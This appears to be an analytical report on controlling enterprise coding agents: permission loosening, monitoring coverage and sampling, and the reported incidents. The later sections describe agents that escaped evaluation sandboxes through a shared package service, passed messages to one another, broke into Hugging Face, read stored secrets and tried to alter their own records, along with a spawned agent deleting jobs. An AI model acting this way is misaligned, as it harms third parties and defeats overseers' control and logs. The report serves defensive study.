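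With 720 prompts and a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to take up about 300 hours of the engineer's time, or more than seven working weeks, for complying to save time on average. If the chance of being caught were 50%, a penalty of about six hours would be enough. With only three prompts, complying would take less time than going around the controls, even without a penalty.

The calculation treats the prompts as one batch, but an engineer writes the rule once and benefits every day. Even at three prompts a day, the rule would make up the time spent writing it on the third day. By this measure, almost everyone should eventually write one. Many people probably don't because three prompts a day aren't annoying enough to act on, which fits Sasse's point about perceived cost. A single prompt can also delay work by far more than 15 seconds. If it appears just after the engineer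 goes to lunch, the agent may wait an hour.

The inequality also leaves out concern for the company and colleagues. An engineer who thinks a broad rule might let an agent delete someone else's work has a reason to comply even if nobody would find out. That reason may weaken with experience, because most sessions with loosened settings end without visible harm.

The evidence on penalties is mixed. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) cites a 1990 study suggesting that stating penalties improves compliance, but notes that later research has challenged this. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that penalties don't deter people if the company doesn't enforce them, and that enforcement becomes unmanageable when a large share of staff would need disciplining.

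### How often users loosen the settings

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. Rules that allowed any shell command accounted for 5%. Another 43% had rules for interpreters, programs such as Python that run whatever script they receive. Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any command. If all three percentages are shares of active users, as they appear to be, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule wrote a broad one (48 out of 49.5).

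Opt-outs were common too. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% includes people who only wanted to avoid approving the same test command repeatedly, so it is a poor measure of risk. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it.

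These figures cover Claude Code users in general, including people who work alone and have no central platform to go around. Some bypass sessions may have run on isolated machines, where working without permission prompts can be a sensible design, as it is for Stripe's minions. The figures also date from before Anthropic made auto mode the default, so the proportions may have changed.

OpenAI's findings about its own staff are less precise but more relevant to an AI company. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who get frequent approval requests and then switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, or write overly broad rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, they found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that started another Codex session with its protections off.

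Trębacz and colleagues attribute these rules to frustration with restrictions that often stopped the agent for mundane actions and made long background sessions impossible. A lack of awareness is unlikely to explain most of the rules, since OpenAI's staff presumably know more than most people about what coding agents can do.

### Why suspending a rule is only a partial repair

Auto mode suspends rules for unrestricted shell access, Python and other script interpreters, and package managers' run commands. Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete, so a broad rule that Claude Code doesn't recognize may still let commands skip the review.

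The rules also stay in the engineer's settings file and apply again as soon as the engineer switches to another mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode to check each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If someone did the same but had forgotten a rule allowing Python commands, those commands could run without a prompt even though they meant to check every call.

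Suspending the rules has no effect on sessions in bypass mode or on other agents that have their own settings. Replacing the broad rule with narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests, is a more lasting fix. Codex administrators can also override the broad rule by requiring approval for all commands that begin with "python", but this would bring back the prompts that led engineers to write the rule, unless an automated reviewer handles them.

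### The dispute over tools at Amazon

Engineers may want a different agent altogether, not just different settings. In a November 2025 memo, Amazon told its engineers that it recommended Kiro, its own coding agent, and did not plan to support additional tools from other companies. Reuters reported the memo in *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), and Amazon confirmed it. Engineers could keep using tools the company already supported. A month earlier, Amazon had marked Codex "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months. It had also briefly given Claude Code that label but removed it after a reporter asked about it.

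About 1,500 Amazon employees supported a call on an internal forum for the company to formally adopt Claude Code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026), which cites Business Insider. At the time, teams needed formal approval to use it for production work. Critics said the policy restricted use broadly instead of matching controls to specific risks. Some also found it awkward to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, when they couldn't use it themselves.

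There was a reasonable case for the restriction. Amazon has to protect its code and its customers' data, and someone must assess the settings and data handling of each additional agent. Kiro also runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so engineers still had access to the underlying technology. Amazon said about 70% of its software engineers used Kiro, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*.

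Security wasn't the only motive, though. The memo asked engineers for feedback to improve Kiro, which Amazon sells, and Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, writes that Amazon barred the alternatives because it wanted to improve Kiro. A company may reasonably want its staff to test its own product. But if engineers suspect that a security rule exists to support a product, they may take later security rules less seriously.

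In May 2026, Amazon made Claude Code available to its staff and said Codex would follow a week later. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that both would run through Bedrock. Engineers got the tools they had asked for, and Amazon kept their model use on a service it runs. An Amazon spokesperson said teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83% of engineers used it. That figure doesn't show which agent engineers preferred, because Amazon had promoted Kiro for months and an engineer can use more than one agent.

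The engineers in these reports complained openly, and the company eventually changed its policy. None of the reports describe engineers secretly using Claude Code, so the dispute is good evidence that they wanted another tool but weak evidence that restrictions lead to workarounds. Choosing an approved agent also doesn't settle how much access it should have. Kiro, the approved agent, was involved in the AWS interruption in December 2025.

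### Should a company loosen a control that people avoid?

Companies don't necessarily have to loosen strict controls to prevent workarounds, because a strict control can be easy to follow. Nineteen of the people whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed said they behaved securely because it took little effort or came as part of something else. One worked in a new office with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight because someone else might sit there the next day. A sandbox can also be both strict and easy to work with, whereas approval prompts are much less strict but interrupt people constantly.

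The evidence that friction causes workarounds also comes largely from people explaining their own behavior, and someone who has broken a rule has a reason to blame the rule. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, likewise reports that employees saw a conflict between security and productive work. It isn't fully independent, because Kirlappos and colleagues say its categories came from a preliminary analysis for their own study. Given OpenAI's experience, friction is still probably a major cause, but nobody has measured how much of the workaround behavior it explains.

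A company can sometimes remove the workaround instead. OpenAI's mandatory settings prevent its engineers from choosing the mode with no sandbox. Stripe's devboxes have no access to production services, and engineers can't add it by writing a permission rule. But an engineer who can't change one agent's settings may start using another agent the company doesn't manage, and the company would then lose both its logs of the work and its limits on the agent.

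Shared systems would still enforce their limits on that agent, but even effective limits can have drawbacks. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls may prevent workarounds but breed resentment. Sasse's examples of the longer-term effects include employees who stopped taking a company laptop with them, stopped working with outside organizations or left the company.

A strict control may prevent more harm than a looser one even when some staff work around it. Suppose a strict control stops 90% of dangerous actions in the sessions it covers, but staff avoid it in 30% of sessions. It then stops 63% of dangerous actions overall (0.9 × 0.7), slightly more than a looser control that stops 60% and that nobody avoids. The looser control becomes the better choice once staff avoid the strict one in more than a third of sessions. That threshold could be lower if those sessions involve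 the riskiest work, or if engineers avoid the control by moving to tools the company can't see.

Loosening a control also helps only if people come back to it. A broad rule stays in a settings file until someone removes it, and engineers used to another agent may not want to switch again. Vorwerck gives examples of people who did change. At the self-driving technology company Nuro, engineers disliked approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them altogether. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, had begun building a filter that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack, but he shelved the project when auto mode became available.

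Zhou's filter resembles shadow security, although Vorwerck doesn't say whether Nuro's security team knew about it. 

Martin Emde, another Gusto engineer, says auto mode let the team remove repeated prompts without compromising safety. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they show that an easier control can persuade people to use it, but not how often this happens.

### Comparing the remedies

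Reducing interruptions is the best remedy for broad rules and bypass mode, because engineers mostly use them to avoid prompts. It makes complying easier for everyone, and nobody has to request anything. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues that people are much more likely to act securely when the secure option is the default and the insecure one takes more time or effort. A sandbox with an automated reviewer comes close to this for routine work, but it doesn't help an engineer whose task needs something the platform forbids.

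That engineer needs a fast exception. If approval takes two days and writing a broad rule takes a minute, many engineers will write the rule, much as employees in the interviews borrowed logins while waiting for their own. The platform team can measure how long its approvals take and give each exception an expiry date. If ten teams request the same package registry, the platform team should probably add it for everyone. But a person quickly approving a long queue of requests may become as inattentive as a user clicking through prompts, so exceptions should be narrow enough that a mistaken one does little damage.

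The most direct response to staff using unapproved tools is to offer them better approved ones. This is also the slowest and most expensive remedy, because the company has to assess each agent, connect it to its systems and keep its settings up to date. Amazon eventually offered the agents through a service it already ran, which reduced some of that work. Asking engineers what they need before choosing a tool could also prevent a long dispute afterward.

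Detecting workarounds makes staff who use them more likely to be caught, but it is at least as useful for finding controls that don't fit the work. OpenAI learned about its staff's Python rules by examining internal traffic. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of how people use the tools). Kirlappos and colleagues say that widespread workarounds also make attacks harder to spot, because unusual activity no longer stands out.

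A platform team that punishes everyone it catches bypassing its controls may soon learn less about workarounds. The interviewees in the shadow security study spoke after the company's security chief had assured them that nobody would identify them or follow up. Eight said that nothing seemed to happen when they had reported security problems. Kirlappos and colleagues warn companies not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that a control works, and recommend measuring the control's effect on people's work after introducing it.

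A platform team could first ask the engineers who wrote the Python rule which scripts kept triggering prompts. It could then allow the harmless scripts by name, send the rest to an automated reviewer, and forbid the broad rule once engineers no longer need it.

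## Monitoring and the environments a platform fails to cover

OpenAI found its engineers' broad Python rules by examining records of what their agents had done. Such monitoring can catch harmful actions that the other controls let through, but only in recorded sessions. Its value therefore depends on its coverage, the share of agents and environments it actually applies to.

### What agent logs add

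Ordinary security logs record events on a machine, such as a process starting, a file changing or a program trying to open a network connection. According to OpenAI, security staff who rely on these logs have to work out for themselves why Codex did something and what the user wanted. Codex can export its own logs, which cover the user's request, approval decisions, tool results, use of connected tool servers, and connections that the network proxy allowed or refused.

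Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clean up old branches, and a dozen branches disappear from the shared server:

| Question | Ordinary security logs | Agent log |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A program started and connected to the server | The agent ran a deletion command, and the server confirmed it |
| What did the engineer ask for? | No record | "Clean up old branches" |
| Who allowed the command? | No record, beyond the login that the server accepted | A rule, an automated reviewer or the engineer |
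| What happened just before? | Other processes and connections, with no stated link between them | Earlier tool calls, refusals and blocked connections |

An investigator with only the ordinary logs might suspect that someone had stolen the engineer's login and might cancel it. The agent log shows that the request was vague and the agent did more than it called for, so issuing a narrower credential would be a better response.

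OpenAI's security team uses both kinds of log. When security software on an employee's machine reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs for that session. It sends its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected behavior, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. The triage agent saves people a lot of reading, but the text it reads may contain planted instructions. Anthropic likewise warns that investigation tools are open to attack, citing the harmful prompt that its staff shared in Slack.

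OpenAI also uses the logs to adjust the platform. They show which tools staff use and how often the network sandbox blocks a connection or triggers a request for approval.

An attack can go unnoticed even when logs are complete. Anthropic points out that once instructions planted in a tool's output have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. This is one reason Anthropic scans tool results before the model reads them. If the log includes the tool's output, an investigator could find the planted instructions later, but nothing about the request itself would prompt anyone to look.

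### Agents that security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint security software, which watches the programs on each employee's computer and reports suspicious activity. When customers' security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they noticed that its virtual machine kept this software out, so the whole agent looked like one opaque process from the outside.

Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If a company collected the logs once an hour, its security team might learn about a leak an hour late.

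Anthropic describes this as a problem for customers of an office product, and doesn't report it on its own engineers' machines. But a platform team that moves coding agents into virtual machines should expect the same conflict. The team could install a sensor inside each machine, though an agent that gained full control of the machine might switch it off. Records from the network proxy and the shared systems that the agent contacts are less detailed, but the agent can't reach them. A careful team would collect both kinds of records, and set an alert for when a machine stops sending them.

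### What 99.9% coverage leaves out

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Among other things, the monitor found agents trying to get around restrictions and to upload files to the public internet.

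OpenAI's monitoring system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one properly. If the monitor covered 20 million sessions, it raised a moderate alert in about one in 20,000.

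The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, a standard rule puts its true rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 20 million sessions, that means at most about three expected cases if the monitor detects every one, or 30 if it detects only one in ten. OpenAI's evidence about missed cases is that the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, along with other incidents. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its aims well might go undetected by both employees and the monitor.

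The 99.9% also applies only to coding traffic. The missing 0.1% came mostly from custom or local setups. If the percentage applied to sessions, about 20,000 would have gone unexamined, compared with the 20 million examined. Like teams that stay off a supported path, these sessions may have the broadest access.

Agents outside coding matter more to the total:

total coverage = (coding share × coding coverage) + (other share × other coverage)

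Suppose coding makes up 60% of agent activity at a company, which monitors 99.9% of its coding activity and none of the rest. Its total coverage is about 60%. Monitoring the remaining 0.1% of coding activity would add 0.06 percentage points, while monitoring half of the other activity would add 20. A platform can therefore have nearly complete coverage of coding and still leave a large share of agent activity unmonitored.

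OpenAI's monitor was also limited by timing. It examined actions after they had happened, so it could shorten a harmful session but couldn't prevent the first harmful step. SecurityBrief New Zealand says a faster version could eventually check actions beforehand.

### Sampling at Anthropic

Anthropic examines some of its internal traffic in full and only samples the rest. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's account of a 186-page report by the company, lists the rates:

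| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses | The model's output | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding harnesses | Input and output | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
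| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to read.

If a monitor samples a share *s* of events at random, the chance that it examines at least one of *k* harmful events is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With ten harmful events, a 25% sample has a 94% chance of including at least one, but a 0.2% sample has only a 2% chance. At 0.2%, a harmful behavior would have to occur about 350 times before the monitor had an even chance of examining it at least once. Sampling can therefore measure common behaviors while examining few events, but it is a poor way to find rare, disastrous ones.

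Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after a series of hacking incidents. According to ai.rud.is, all of the incidents occurred in the traffic that was sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

In another incident, Anthropic had no records. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents in bypass mode. These agents weren't monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing.

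Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record of the session. It therefore can't be sure whether to improve the agent's judgment or worry about its aims. Anthropic says newer controls would very likely have prevented the switch to bypass mode. Its monitoring after the fact still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

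Even where the monitoring applies, it is not hard to avoid. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable it, which the public version of the report leaves out. A staff member of METR, an independent research organization, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

A single setting can also turn off both a safeguard and the log that would show it was off. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave Anthropic feedback on its models worked without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they flagged, and the gap lasted through about 133 million exchanges. The incident didn't involve coding agents, but a platform team could easily make the same mistake with a switch that turns off both a sandbox and its log.

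### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, ran in a research environment separate from the one where OpenAI's engineers use Codex.

The workloads had no direct internet access, so OpenAI gave them a shared service that fetched software packages from outside for them. Many workloads used the same credential for it. Flaws in the service let the agents use its internet access for themselves, so blocking the workloads' own connections did not isolate them as the designers had assumed. This was another confused deputy problem, involving network access instead of the file permissions in the Tymshare case.

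The designers had also treated separate test runs as isolated from each other. But agents used the package service to leave messages, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request and identified 1,200 agents that had communicated this way, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

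OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An outage of the package service, with signs that someone had gained administrator control | Took the service offline, revoked agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter limits |
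| July 7 | The rebuilt service in operation | Resumed hacking evaluations |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Investigated and began stopping the active runs |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
| July 21 | Further evidence linking its agents to the break-in | Disclosed the incident publicly |

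Agents reached the internet again on July 8, the day after the restart, through a different flaw in the package service. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

When the decision was made on June 27 to let the run continue, the responders already knew that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and as a route through the network. An internal team had also noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access a month earlier, around May 26. The run may have been allowed to continue because the activity looked less alarming once the responders had linked it to a hacking test, which is supposed to produce hacking.

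By July 5, the evidence was much more serious, so OpenAI closed the routes it had found. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance. The restart therefore put agents with the same goals and habit of cooperating back beside a service that could reach the internet.

Those agents had a strong reason to look for another way out. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in. OpenAI wants coding agents to be persistent, but when a task is impossible, persistence can lead them to search for forbidden routes.

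#### Five and a half hours

The first alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 entries in the company's secrets store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This activity was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, but it shows how much agents can do while people are still trying to understand an alert.

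Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models mainly responsible, but then found another version still running on July 29. A company can stop its models quickly only if it has an up-to-date list of which ones are running where.

The agents also tried to alter records of their own actions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents wanted their solutions to look legitimate to the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. A platform team should keep such logs where the agents can't write to them.

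### Why the coding monitor did not help

OpenAI runs ExploitGym without the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it can't measure what a model can do if the model refuses to try. The agents also ran without Auto-review or the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding more than on research workloads, so the 99.9% figure from March could have been accurate even if the monitoring gave no protection here.

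The safeguards that would have blocked the hacking were removed for a good reason, but that reason didn't apply to monitoring. A monitor can observe a model without blocking its requests, so the test still measures what the model can do. If anything, an environment needs more monitoring when it has fewer other controls to stop a mistake.

Monitoring is harder during training because, if a monitor's alerts affect a model's rewards, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the behavior it flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that the company modified for this reason before using it in training.

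### Closing the indirect routes

OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system. The one exception is a service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

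OpenAI wants these layers to be independent. If an agent gets past each layer in 1 of every 100 attempts, two independent layers would let through 1 attempt in 10,000. But if both layers trust the same service, a single flaw in it could defeat both, and the rate could stay at 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 10,000, an agent may get through when a company runs an evaluation thousands of times, so the company still needs to detect when that happens.

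OpenAI is setting a common minimum for monitoring accounts, networks and administrative systems across its research environments. It is also adding sensors on the underlying machines, tripwires that raise an alert when touched, and automated tests of whether the controls still work. It has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and evaluation of frontier models. Its goal is to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Measuring coverage against all of those workloads is much better than measuring it against coding traffic, but OpenAI doesn't say how close it is to the goal.

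### Authority to stop a run

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

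The new rule reverses the default when people are unsure. The June 27 run continued because nobody decided to stop it, but a run should now stop unless someone can show that the alert is wrong. On July 19, agents reached the secrets store about two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, so a pause after 30 minutes could have prevented that theft. But responders would have needed to know which run to pause, and they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, which should make this easier.

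The rule will also interrupt valid research. If the monitors raise ten severe alerts a month and teams can quickly dismiss seven, the other three will cause pauses, even if all three later prove harmless. A pause of a few hours would often be minor compared with the July incident, but repeated pauses would give researchers a reason to dismiss alerts too quickly or run their experiments somewhere else.

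How well the duty to pause works also depends on what counts as a false alert. Responders on June 27 could have argued that a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The duty would work better if each evaluation had a written scope and anything outside it counted as a real alert, whatever the purpose of the test. Anthropic had a similar problem in training. Its automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

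OpenAI plans to specify in advance who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. After July 5, the decision to restart the service proved at least as important as the decision to take it offline.

### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on a set of runs from the incident, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

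Both claims are the company's own judgments in hindsight. OpenAI improved its ability to find this kind of behavior after learning what the agents had done, so detecting the same events again is easier than detecting unfamiliar ones. It doesn't report how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the systems would also have flagged. The second number matters especially in a hacking evaluation. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged ExploitGym's high-risk responses as unsafe, but they could also do that in a run where the agent behaved well.

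Paging staff might not have been enough either, since people received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue. The claim about Auto-review has a similar weakness, because a persistent group of agents could still have found a dangerous action that worked even if the reviewer blocked most of them. Auto-review would probably have slowed the agents down, though, and given staff more warning.

The outside review can't settle these questions because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13, which excludes the June 27 and July 5 decisions. They did receive about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which is unusually good access for outsiders. In a more convincing test of the new monitor, another organization would design unfamiliar incidents, mix them with ordinary research, and measure both misses and false alarms.

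### The same gap at Anthropic

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards in an outside company's evaluation environment. They had been told that they had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left it open.

The earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had the records but apparently had no monitor that flagged these sessions to anyone.

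Anthropic says its monitoring of internal coding agents did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most, automated systems only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterward. The company had also relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations and added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delay of OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but it also ends some harmless tasks. Outside organizations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to state the permitted targets in every prompt, check that tasks are solvable and confirm that the environment is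 sealed before starting.

Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, and is building controls into the service that runs its models so that employees can't accidentally start an agent with weaker protections. The service is a good place for these controls because an agent that uses the company's model has to send its requests there, even if an engineer replaces the harness, changes laptops or builds a new test environment. The service could refuse requests from any environment that hasn't been registered for monitoring, so a gap in coverage would cause an error that somebody has to deal with. This wouldn't cover agents that run on another company's model, so the network limits would have to cover those.
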